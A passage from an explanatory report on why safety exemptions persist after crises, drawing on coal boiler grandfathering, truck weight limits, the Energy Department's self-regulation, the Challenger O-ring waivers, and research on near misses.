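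Bialek and colleagues compared exempt boilers across the industry with those under the new rules, adjusting for age, size, local conditions and other sulphur regulations. The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. These figures imply an annual chance of retirement of about 1.6% instead of 4%. If both rates held, 72% of exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44% without the exemption.

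The result depends heavily on the adjustments. In the raw data, exempt boilers ran less and were more likely to have retired, as one would expect of older machines. But two patterns support the economists' reading. The effect was weaker in states with strict sulphur rules of their own, where the federal exemption saved owners less. Boilers from 1983 to 1992, most of which had to meet the new rules, were also slightly less likely to survive until 2014 than those from the decade before.

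The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2022 draft put it at 1.5 percentage points and about 800 hours. The estimate of the harm changed far more, from as much as $65 billion for the year 1998 in the draft to at most $2.5 billion a year in the published version. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the study, was already a prominent critic of the exemption. He and Jack Lienke had attacked it in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016). The effect may be limited to industries with very costly rules, since an earlier study by Arik Levinson found no significant link between the exemption and the age of printing and paint factories.

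The coal plants support the economic half of Coate and Morris's argument, that firms invest in response to an exemption and then depend on it. They do not test the political half, because the exemption had no expiry date and owners did not need to win a vote to keep it. Owners did need to avoid a finding that they had modified their plants. According to GAO, the Environmental Protection Agency investigated 831 coal units and alleged violations at 467, although courts sometimes disagreed with the agency. Settlements required owners to install about $12.8 billion worth of pollution controls.

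### Heavier trucks after the oil embargo

One change in truck weights began in a crisis, though the evidence is a sequence of laws and not a measured effect. In 1973, Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States. On January 2, 1974, President Nixon signed a law setting a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel, according to HISTORY.com's *President Nixon signs national speed limit into law* (2009). Slower trucks delivered less freight in a day, so Congress compensated their owners by raising the maximum weight on interstate highways from 73,280 to 80,000 pounds.

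The White House's *Enrolled Bill* (1975), a memo to President Ford, said the bill would raise truck weight limits for the first time in nearly two decades and warned that independent truckers might strike if he vetoed it. Motorists' and railway associations objected that one clause might let as many as 15 states exceed the new limit, which they considered a serious safety hazard. Ford's staff replied that the clause covered only two states and that the added weight posed no significant safety problem, especially with trucks driving more slowly.

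President Ford signed the bill allowing heavier trucks, which the oil embargo and lower speeds had helped to justify. The embargo ended, and Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, but the federal weight limit was still 80,000 pounds in October 2012, according to a Federal Highway Administration report to Congress.

The public cost is large but spread across all road users and taxpayers. GAO's *Truck Weight and Its Effect on Highways* (1979) reported that a five-axle truck at the 80,000-pound limit has the same impact on an interstate as 9,600 cars. A common engineering rule of thumb is that pavement damage rises with the fourth power of axle load, so a truck that is 9% heavier, with its weight distributed the same way, would do about 42% more damage.

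Congress repeatedly protected equipment that was already on the road. When it set the first federal weight limits in 1956, it let states that already allowed heavier trucks continue to allow them. A 1964 report to Congress recommended phasing out that exemption, but Congress expanded it in 1974. By the 1990s many states routinely allowed trucks of more than 110,000 pounds, according to U.S. DOT's *Truck Size and Weight Limits* (1997). A 1982 law barred states from tightening size limits in ways that would ban trailers already in legal use.

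The 1982 law also forced six Mississippi Valley states to accept 80,000-pound trucks. They had kept the old limit, which created a barrier to heavier trucks crossing the country. A truck built for the new limit was worth more to its owner if every state on its route allowed that weight, so each state that raised its limit gave truckers more reason to press the remaining states to do the same.

But the crisis may have affected only the timing. The 1964 report had already recommended the increases in axle weight limits that Congress adopted ten years later. It had also proposed protecting bridges by replacing the limit on total weight with a formula based on the number and spacing of axles. Truckers might therefore have won heavier loads without the embargo, and the new limit might have lasted even if nobody had bought a truck to take advantage of it.

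## Agencies that want to keep the power to waive

Officials may have their own reasons to keep an exemption, apart from pressure from firms, so it can last even if no firm cares about it. They may want bigger budgets or freedom from outside control. A crisis may also leave behind agencies and laws, which the agencies' staff then defend.

### Budgets, autonomy and Higgs's ratchet

The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to enlarge their budgets, since pay, promotion and prestige tend to grow with them. They can succeed because they know what their work costs and legislators do not. Suppose Congress values an agency's first inspection team at $10 million a year, the second at $9 million, the third at $8 million and so on, and each team costs $6 million. Congress should stop at four or five teams. But nine teams are worth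 $54 million in total, which is also what they cost, so an agency that can present nine as the only workable number may get them all.

Niskanen's theory that officials seek larger budgets does not explain safety exemptions well. An agency that suspends its inspections needs fewer inspectors, so officials who want a larger budget should want inspections to resume. They would favour the exemption only if handling applications for it took more staff than enforcing the rule.

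The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that many officials care more about autonomy than about money. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he described agencies that avoided new work because it would bring rivals, critics or outside supervision. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement. Officials with this motive would value being able to waive rules without asking anyone, and would dislike having another agency inspect them.

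Robert Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), divided the growth of government around a crisis into five phases. Government starts at its normal size, expands when the emergency begins, stays large until the emergency ends, then shrinks and settles at a new normal. He called this a ratchet because the shrinking stops early, leaving government larger or more powerful than it would have been without the crisis. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) lists some of what remains: emergency agencies, emergency laws, and court decisions that set precedents for normal times. The staff of a surviving agency have jobs and powers to defend. But Higgs gives most weight to a change in the public's political outlook, which does not depend on officials' self-interest.

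### When the ratchet applies to a safety exemption

Higgs explained why the state gains power, but a safety exemption usually frees private firms from a restriction. An agency that suspends a rule gives up some control over those firms, so officials who want power should be eager to restore the rule.

His argument does apply if an agency exempts itself, because the rule it escapes limited the state. It also applies if officials can choose which firms to exempt. A firm that needs a waiver depends on their goodwill, and they can attach conditions they could not otherwise impose.

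Officials who want this discretion could let every waiver expire and still oppose a law that took away their power to grant new ones. The health secretary's power under section 1135, for instance, outlasted the pandemic waivers.

Agencies also end waivers before they have to, as CMS did for nursing homes in April 2022. Officials have to review waiver applications and check that conditions are met, and they may be blamed if someone gets hurt. A union lawsuit against FSIS over line speed waivers for chicken plants lasted nearly three years. An agency that cared only about avoiding work and blame might often prefer a uniform rule.

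### The Energy Department's offer to give up its exemption

The US Department of Energy, which makes nuclear weapons and runs research laboratories, is a better test of the argument because it exempts itself. With few exceptions, its own staff check the safety of its sites, instead of OSHA or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants. GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) traces this arrangement to national security concerns about nuclear weapons production and calls the department the only federal agency with such an exemption. The exemption covered 3,500 nuclear facilities in 13 states.

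After the Cold War, the department proposed to give up the exemption. In 1993 Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that she would seek outside regulation of worker safety. A 1994 bill would have required the NRC to license all the department's new nuclear facilities, but Congress did not pass it. The department then set up an advisory committee, which concluded in December 1995 that widespread contamination and the cost of cleaning it up showed that "self-regulation has failed". A group of the department's senior executives proposed handing over regulation to the NRC and OSHA within ten years, starting with legislation by the end of 1998. In late 1996 the department promised to submit a bill, but did not.

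O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, decided to try outside regulation first. On November 21, 1997, he and the NRC's chairman agreed to simulate it at six to ten sites over two years. The department had previously planned how to hand over regulation, but the pilots were meant to help decide whether to do so at all. Officials nevertheless told GAO that the department's position had not changed and that this was a "more business-like" approach.

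The department and the NRC completed pilots at only three sites: the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a storage basin for nuclear fuel at Savannah River in South Carolina. GAO objected that none of them had a reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination, although sites with these hazards were the reason for seeking outside regulation. Berkeley's managers were willing to take part because they were confident of doing well. The NRC estimated that regulating Berkeley would take a fifth of one employee's time, whereas in 1995 it had estimated that regulating the whole department would take 1,100 to 1,600 more staff.

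Gary Jones's (1999) testimony to Congress for GAO, *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, dates the end of the pilots to June 1998, but an NRC status report (1998) records work at Savannah River between mid-June and mid-September. On September 11, the Department of Energy told GAO that it would still submit legislation for some of its research laboratories.

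Five months later the department abandoned the plan. Secretary Bill Richardson told a Senate subcommittee in a letter on February 19, 1999, that the pilots had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits, and that costs and difficulties seemed to outweigh the benefits. He cited unresolved questions about licensing and upgrading old facilities, and thought the money would be better spent on other missions. In a second letter, to a House subcommittee on March 31, he added that the department and the NRC disagreed about the value of outside regulation and about how much flexibility, or how many exemptions, the department should get.

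Congress could have ended the exemption without the department's support. A bill to do so was introduced in the House on March 14, 2000, but its last major action came on May 11, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3907* (2000). By June 2002 the department was calling its position "neutral" and wanted another study, according to GAO's *Observations on Using External Agencies to Regulate Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2002).

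### Self-interest or an honest belief in discretion

Richardson could have written the same letters whether he wanted to protect the department's autonomy or believed that outside regulation would waste money. Telling these motives apart requires a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour.

One such situation arises when an outside regulator offers the same flexibility. Officials whose only concern is that unusual sites need flexible rules should be largely satisfied, but those who want autonomy would still object because someone else would be making the decisions.

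The Department of Energy estimated that moving to NRC regulation would cost $7 million to $23 million at the three sites, and possibly $75 million more at Berkeley if the NRC required the laboratory to dismantle two old accelerators early. It also counted about $4 million for radiation alarms at Oak Ridge. According to Jones, the NRC had told the department that it would probably waive both requirements, yet the department still counted them as possible costs. This suggests that officials cared about who held the power to waive, although a cautious manager might have budgeted for a refusal because the NRC had not promised the waivers.

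Officials took the $75 million figure from a 1992 report, even though the laboratory had since given the department newer figures about half as high. The laboratory also planned to dismantle the accelerators anyway, so most of the $75 million was not a cost of outside regulation. Both errors raised the apparent cost of outside regulation, though honest mistakes should sometimes lower it. GAO had long criticised the department's self-regulation and may not have been neutral, but the NRC's chairman also told Congress that the department's estimates were considerably too high (Dicus (1999), in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*).

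The NRC also had an interest in the outcome, but apparently not a strong one. Its budget was at a record low after inflation, and regulating the whole department would have brought it more than a thousand new staff, so Niskanen would expect its leaders to campaign for the job. They endorsed taking it on in 1997, but in 1999 Dicus told Congress "we do not seek this additional work" and insisted that any new duties come with new money, because she worried that the work would otherwise distract the agency from civilian plants.

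The department also had a good case. The NRC found that the department's own requirements generally made sites about as safe as NRC regulation would, provided that staff followed them. It also acknowledged that its rules for closing nuclear sites might need changing for places with large amounts of old contamination. OSHA found 75 violations, 54 of them serious, in a trial inspection at Oak Ridge, but said these findings were typical of commercial sites of similar size. Outside regulation might therefore have added little safety at the pilot sites. However, these were the department's easier sites, and outside inspectors would have helped ensure that staff followed the requirements.

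Any explanation based on self-interest must also account for O'Leary's attempt to give up the exemption. She, Peña and Richardson all served under President Clinton, so a change of party cannot explain the reversal. Perhaps the department wanted credibility after years of criticism, since managers at Berkeley and Oak Ridge told GAO that outside regulation would bring it. But if the department made the offer to gain credibility and retreated to keep its autonomy, self-interest can explain anything it might have done.

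The law helped the exemption survive, whatever the officials' motives, because it set no expiry date. O'Leary therefore needed Congress to pass a new law, while Richardson could keep the exemption by doing nothing.

### The dispute over outside access in 2026

The Department of Energy still regulates itself. In its annual report on dealings with its outside safety board, it describes itself as "regulator and owner" of its sites (Department of Energy, 2026). Congress created that board, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), in 1988 to review the safety of defence sites. The board can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot license a site or punish anyone.

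In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order claiming the right to decide what the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) could see. Congress responded by limiting the Secretary's power to refuse access. The DNFSB (2025) reported no refusals for the first half of 2025. But from October its staff found more of their requests going unanswered, and that month the board fell to one member out of five, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

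On March 10, 2026, two senior officials instructed the department's field offices to withhold draft safety standards from the board. Staff who thought a request might exceed the board's authority were to refer it to headquarters before answering. The officials wrote that "DOE's own independence" must be protected, which is very close to the motive Wilson described. They also gave legal reasons, including that the board's functions do not cover the safety of atomic weapons and that many buildings at the sites are not defence nuclear facilities. In a letter to Secretary Chris Wright, the DNFSB (2026) replied that the law entitles it to whatever information it considers necessary for its work, including information about weapons, with only narrow exceptions.

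In July the DNFSB (2026) told Congress of eight explicit refusals and called its problems with access the worst in its history. One refusal concerned permanent exemptions from rules on analysing and controlling nuclear hazards. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that makes nuclear weapons, had approved the exemptions for two facilities at the Pantex plant in Texas. The board asked for the technical reviews behind the approvals, but the administration refused to provide them because it considered them "intended strictly for internal purposes".

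The refusal to share the reviews fits a desire for autonomy better than the disputed cost estimates of 1999 do. Officials may have wanted to protect frank internal advice, but the law forbids the board to publish such material. Sharing the reviews would mainly have exposed the decision to outside experts who could not overturn it, and an official who believed the exemptions were safe would have had little to lose from that.

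The department had cooperated earlier, giving the board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests in the year to September 2025. The later refusals may stem more from the current administration than from any lasting interest of the department's staff, since the 2018 order and the 2026 memo were both issued under President Trump.

The restrictions are also weaker evidence about what happens after an emergency, because the department is expanding weapons production again. Critics connect them to that expansion. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a programme called Project Velocity, which the group believes the department started to weaken safety rules and oversight at weapons production sites. In late November, the board still could not get full access to the department's Nevada site (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top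 safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026).

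## Uneventful operation read as proof of safety

Some exemptions outlast a crisis because nothing goes wrong while they are in force. Anyone who wants the old rule back then has to argue against months or years without an accident. This can happen without self-interest, since the firm, the agency and the public may all honestly conclude that the rule was unnecessary, and sometimes they are right. But if a rule guards against a disaster that would be rare even without it, a long run without accidents is likely whether or not the rule reduces the risk.

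In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged in 2015), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people in an organisation can gradually come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal. She called this the normalization of deviance. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

### Rubber seals that were not supposed to burn

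Two solid rocket boosters helped lift each shuttle. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every "field joint" between segments. The primary ring had to hold back the burning gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. A layer of putty shielded both from the heat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard therefore allowed no erosion of the rings.

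Engineers doubted the design before the shuttle flew. A 1977 test showed that pressure bent the metal parts of the joint away from each other, which could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, called the design unacceptable in a report that year and again in a 1979 memo. Thiokol did not think the test proved there was a serious problem.

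NASA required most shuttle systems to keep working safely after one failure. In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal and reclassified the joint as one with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The joint no longer met the requirement, so NASA waived it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two shuttle officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. The next 19 flights all returned safely.

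### How each review started from the last one

Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol repeatedly went through the same five steps. A signal of danger appeared, someone officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew.

The tenth shuttle flight, in February 1984, is a clear example. After it landed, inspectors found a charred patch on a primary ring in a field joint. Thiokol filed a problem report and Marshall began tracking the damage. Engineers then calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of the ring, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed. On March 30, reviewers at NASA headquarters accepted that some erosion might occur, and the next flight launched a week later.

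The safety margin was about 5%. More importantly, erosion had once been a sign that the design was not working, but now it had an allowable limit. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected to this reasoning in an appendix to its report. He argued that because the rings were not designed to erode, any erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and the part of the ring that remained was not a safety margin.

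At later reviews, engineers asked whether new damage fell within what they had already seen and accepted. The limit could therefore rise each time the damage got worse, without anyone deciding to abandon the original standard. The Commission compiled the damage flight by flight. These were some of the main steps:

| Flight | Damage to the O-rings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring, the deepest ever found in a field joint | No mention at the headquarters review for the next flight |
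| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint | Accepted, with a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 15th, January 1985 | Soot past the primary rings in two field joints; first sign of heat on a secondary ring | Accepted because of "limited exposure and redundancy" |
| 17th, April 1985 | 0.171 inches of erosion on a nozzle joint's primary ring, which never sealed; 0.032 inches on the secondary | A formal constraint on launches, which the project manager then waived for each flight |
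| 22nd, October 1985 | Nozzle erosion; soot past the primary rings in two field joints | No mention at the headquarters review for the next flight |

The appeal to redundancy in early 1985 came two years after NASA had officially stopped counting the secondary ring as a backup.

Damage also became much more common. Two of the first nine flights came back with erosion or signs of heat on an O-ring, not counting one whose boosters sank, compared with twelve of the next fifteen. Part of the increase came from a safety check. Before each flight, technicians pumped gas between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Raising the test pressure blew more holes in the putty, through which hot gas could later reach the ring. When the pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Engineers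 knew about this side effect but accepted it because at low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring.

The 17th flight should have shaken confidence in the calculations. Engineers by then predicted at most 0.070 inches of erosion, but the nozzle-joint ring had lost more than twice that. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later questioned Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall. She suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. Mulloy answered that the low-pressure test had missed a ring that could never have sealed, and that testing at higher pressure solved the problem.

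Mulloy had nevertheless imposed a launch constraint in July 1985. A constraint was supposed to hold up launches until engineers fixed the problem or had good grounds to think it would not happen on the next flight. Mulloy took it to mean that each review had to check whether the latest damage fitted earlier experience, and he waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Commission, senior shuttle managers did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol asked to close this one, although its engineers were still looking for a solution, and on January 23, 1986, staff marked it closed by mistake. Challenger launched five days later and, because the problem was marked closed, did not need a waiver.

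On the evening before that launch, forecasters expected temperatures in the low 20s Fahrenheit (about −5°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly and recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F. Even this limit came from experience, since it was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged it, partly because soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break, and one of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". After the break, the company recommended launching.

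The participants in that call had compared the temperatures of only the damaged flights and found no pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had suffered heat damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The undamaged flights had reassured people for years, but they could also have shown that warm weather partly explained the good results.

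### Misconduct or mistake

The Commission called the decision to launch flawed. It blamed managers at Marshall for keeping problems from their superiors, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers under pressure from NASA, an important customer. It was just as critical of the years of accepted erosion. The Commission thought NASA and Thiokol had taken growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time", which Feynman compared to Russian roulette.

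Vaughan started from a similar view. She had studied corporate misconduct, and NASA seemed to have broken its own rules to keep to its schedule. She changed her mind in the National Archives, where she checked three of the most controversial apparent violations and found that all of them followed NASA's procedures, as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan also found that a waiver was a formal procedure with its own reviews and paperwork, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary by an aviation safety consultancy. The Commission had treated the waivers as managers casually brushing requirements aside. In her account, people believed their analysis, so they were not gambling.

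In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings looked weaker at the time than they did afterwards. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that they seemed to show that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA halted flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its budget and timetable left little room to investigate damage that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Officials above the project relied on the project's own engineers for information. An 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage, which named cold as a concern, had become a single chart with no mention of temperature by the time it reached headquarters.

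The Commission's own evidence suggests that not everyone had come to see erosion as normal. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed field joint could kill the crew, and criticised the "mistakenly accepted position" of flying without fear of failure. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it solved the problem. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later wrote a book accusing some people at NASA and Thiokol of being untruthful after the accident. The statistician Edward Tufte argued that a complete chart of damage and temperature would probably have changed the decision to launch, although Aerossurance notes that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had gathered in one place.

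Still, before January 27 the engineers who worried did not formally recommend stopping flights. Ebeling admitted that he had not raised his view with "the right people", and Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, meaning conditions like those of earlier flights. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the full history of the damage and concluded that it was safe to continue flying. Normalization therefore describes the organisations' official position better than the individual engineers' private beliefs.

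The disagreement matters in practice because replacing managers should help if their recklessness was the problem, but if people were following the rules, their successors could make the same mistake.

### Columbia and the limits of replacing managers

After Challenger, NASA replaced the managers responsible for the launch decision, who were transferred or retired early. It also redesigned the booster joint, let engineers take part at every level of launch review, and set up a new safety office. The next 87 flights returned safely.

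On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle during re-entry on February 1, again killing seven people. Foam had a history much like that of the O-rings. The original requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam came off on most flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and engineers came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster, and NASA cleared the next flight. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that it could be the cause.

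The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Challenger and Columbia accidents had similar organisational causes. Unlike the Rogers Commission, it gave organisational causes as much weight as physical ones. It traced the production pressure on NASA to decisions by the White House and Congress, which set the agency's budget. It also found that NASA had not fully carried out the earlier reforms. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency, but the staff at each NASA centre still reported to that centre's director and relied on funding from the activities they were supposed to check.

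The Columbia accident supports Vaughan's account over one based only on bad managers, since new managers accepted a new kind of damage in much the same way. However, Vaughan worked on the Board's staff as a researcher and writer, and the Board used her book for its comparison, so its findings do not independently confirm her account. The accident also does not show that the Commission's advice was wrong, because NASA never properly tried the most important part of it.

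### What 24 safe flights could show

Challenger's last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and that one flight's outcome does not affect another's. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup>. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

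(1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/24</sup> ≈ 0.117

After 24 flights without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the risk was still about 12% per flight. Dividing 3 by the number of safe trials approximates this bound, giving 12.5% here.

Feynman reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The flights could hardly tell these estimates apart:

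| Chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 2 in 135 | 70% |
| 12% | 5% |

Someone who initially thought the managers and the engineers were equally likely to be right should have lowered the probability that the engineers were right from 50% to 44% after the 24 flights. The loss of Challenger would then have raised it to over 99.8%. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to show, at the same 95% standard, that the risk was below 1 in 100,000. At its 1985 rate of nine flights a year, that would have taken about 33,000 years.

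The shuttle retired in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, about one loss per 68 flights. If that had been the risk from the start, the first 24 flights would have had a 70% chance of all returning safely. The true risk may have differed before and after the redesign of the boosters, so that rate is only an average. The 87 safe flights before Columbia's last mission were better evidence than the first 24, but even they only lowered the upper bound on the risk to 3.4% per flight.

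These calculations give NASA too much credit because they treat every flight as a test of the same thing. No earlier flight had tested the shuttle's joints at temperatures anywhere near Challenger's 31°F.

### How people judge a lucky escape

The O-ring flights were near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. Whether people learn from a near miss depends on whether they see it as a narrow escape or a success.

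Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors. Each participant read about a space mission that ended in success, a near miss or failure, and rated the mission manager's performance. Participants gave the manager in the near miss ratings similar to those of the successful manager, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed. The near-miss mission had escaped failure by chance, so participants were giving its manager credit for something the manager did not control.

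An official who relaxes a safety rule can benefit in the same way. If a disaster is narrowly avoided, colleagues may credit the official with a success, and someone who wants to restore the rule has no failure to cite.

In a second set of experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, people who knew about earlier near misses were more likely to choose a riskier option over a safer one. The results suggested that they felt safer without necessarily lowering the probability of failure they would give if asked, so a sensible revision of the odds after harmless outcomes may not explain their choice. If the same thing happens in an agency, officials might become more willing to accept a risk while their written assessment of it stays unchanged.

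Other work found similar effects outside space flight. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, concluded that people who had escaped harm by luck appeared to mistake that luck for resilience. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, describes research in which the outcome also influenced how pilots judged close calls.

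The way a near miss is described can reverse the effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon's *Close encounters* contrasts this with near misses that draw attention to how the harm almost happened, which make people more likely to take precautions. For example, people are more likely to prepare for the next hurricane if they are told that the last one "nearly hit us" than if they are told that the same storm "missed us". In three further studies, organisational messages that stressed accountability, the importance of the project or caution about risk made both business students and NASA staff look at near misses more critically.

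The results come mostly from imaginary scenarios in which participants risked nothing. Field evidence is more mixed. Dillon cites a 1998 study of South Carolina residents, some of whom had evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. That false alarm only slightly affected their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. A false alarm differs somewhat from a lucky escape, but either could lead people to ignore a threat.

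The best real-world test comes from airlines. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley used US data from 1990 to 2007 to see whether an airline's safety improved after near misses. It improved when the danger had been obvious, but not when the incident gave no clear warning of serious harm. According to Georgetown University's account of the study, such complacency arises partly because success makes decision-makers settle into routines and stop looking for improvements.

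### When a safe record is good evidence

Ignoring uneventful operation altogether would be just as mistaken. If a rule prevents nothing, operating without it will be uneventful, and officials need some way to identify such rules. How much they can learn from an uneventful period depends mainly on how often the harm would happen without the rule if the rule mattered.

Suppose one in 1,000 patients suffers a minor injury during a medical procedure when staff follow a rule meant to prevent it. If dropping the rule doubled the risk, 100,000 procedures would produce about 200 injuries instead of 100. Chance alone would rarely move the number by more than about 20 or 30. If clinics drop the rule and the number stays near 100, that is strong evidence that they can do without it, provided they keep counting the injuries and treat similar patients.

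Suppose a safety rule cuts the chance of an explosion at a chemical plant from 1 in 1,000 per year to 1 in 10,000. If 100 plants operate without the rule for three years, there is a 74% chance that none of them will explode. If the rule were useless, and the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 without it, the chance would be 97%. A clean record is likely either way, so it should change officials' minds about the rule only slightly.

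An uneventful period can also include fewer tests of safety than it seems to. If a nursing home skipped fire drills for two years under the pandemic waiver and had no fire, those 730 days never tested whether its staff could still evacuate residents. A hundred plants with the same faulty valve may all fail in the same heat wave, so a mild summer at all of them is not a hundred separate tests.

People who look only at the exemptions still in force can also overestimate their safety, because the ones that led to disasters have been removed. Suppose 100 exemptions each carry a 5% chance per year of causing a disaster, after which officials restore the old rule. After ten years, about 60 exemptions will remain, none of which will have caused a disaster, though each will still carry the same 5% annual risk.

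Officials can often learn more from minor damage than from the absence of disaster. Before Challenger, NASA had lost no shuttles, but 14 flights had come back with burnt or heated seals. Likewise, in the poultry case, contamination is common enough for repeated *Salmonella* tests to provide useful evidence about faster lines. Uneventful years are much weaker evidence about workers' injuries, since plants did not have to measure strain before the speed-up.

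### From the shuttle to crisis exemptions

Before the Challenger accident, NASA waived its requirement for a backup seal during a routine flight programme, so the waiver was not a crisis exemption that should have lapsed when an emergency ended. The case is an example of how people can grow used to a waiver, but it is not evidence that emergencies make this more likely than ordinary schedules do.

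Hindsight is a bigger problem, because writers usually apply Vaughan's concept after a disaster. They have since extended it to hospitals, oil rigs and, in a 2026 paper, AI developers. The shuttle came back with anomalies on many parts after every mission, as Vaughan points out, and most of the damage that NASA accepted never destroyed anything. Estimating how often accepting anomalies ends badly would also require counting the cases in which it ended well.

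An organisation may notice a departure from its standard, review it, accept it and carry on because it has learned that the standard was too strict. This is easier to distinguish from mistaking uneventful operation for proof of safety if officials write down beforehand which result would make them restore the rule, and then keep to it. NASA's engineers had made such a prediction when they calculated the maximum O-ring erosion. When the April 1985 flight exceeded it, they explained why the affected joint was a special case, and the flights continued.

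If this explanation is right, crisis exemptions from rules meant to prevent rare disasters should last longer than those from rules meant to prevent frequent, visible harm, even if no firm lobbies for them. The US nursing home waivers only partly support this prediction. CMS ended them early because of harm that was common and easy to count. But in the same round it also restored quarterly fire drills, without waiting for a deadly fire, so a clean record does not always keep an exemption in place, even when the hazard is rare.

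## Forgotten standards and fading attention

An exemption can also last because hardly anyone thinks about the old rule any more. Staff in a hospital or factory may stop comparing their work with the old standard, so the relaxed practice looks normal to them. Voters, reporters and legislators may know that the rule changed but have moved on to other things.

Forgetting mostly affects practice, because staff may keep working in the relaxed way even after the rule has officially returned, like the employees of US health care providers who no longer realised that their routines depended on a waiver. When outsiders stop paying attention, the main effect is on the law, because an exemption without an expiry date stays in force until someone with the power to end it does so.

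### Shifting baselines

In a short 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation in his field treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats that smaller number as normal. Experts can therefore lose their earlier point of comparison, and the standard can fall a long way, without anyone being careless or dishonest.

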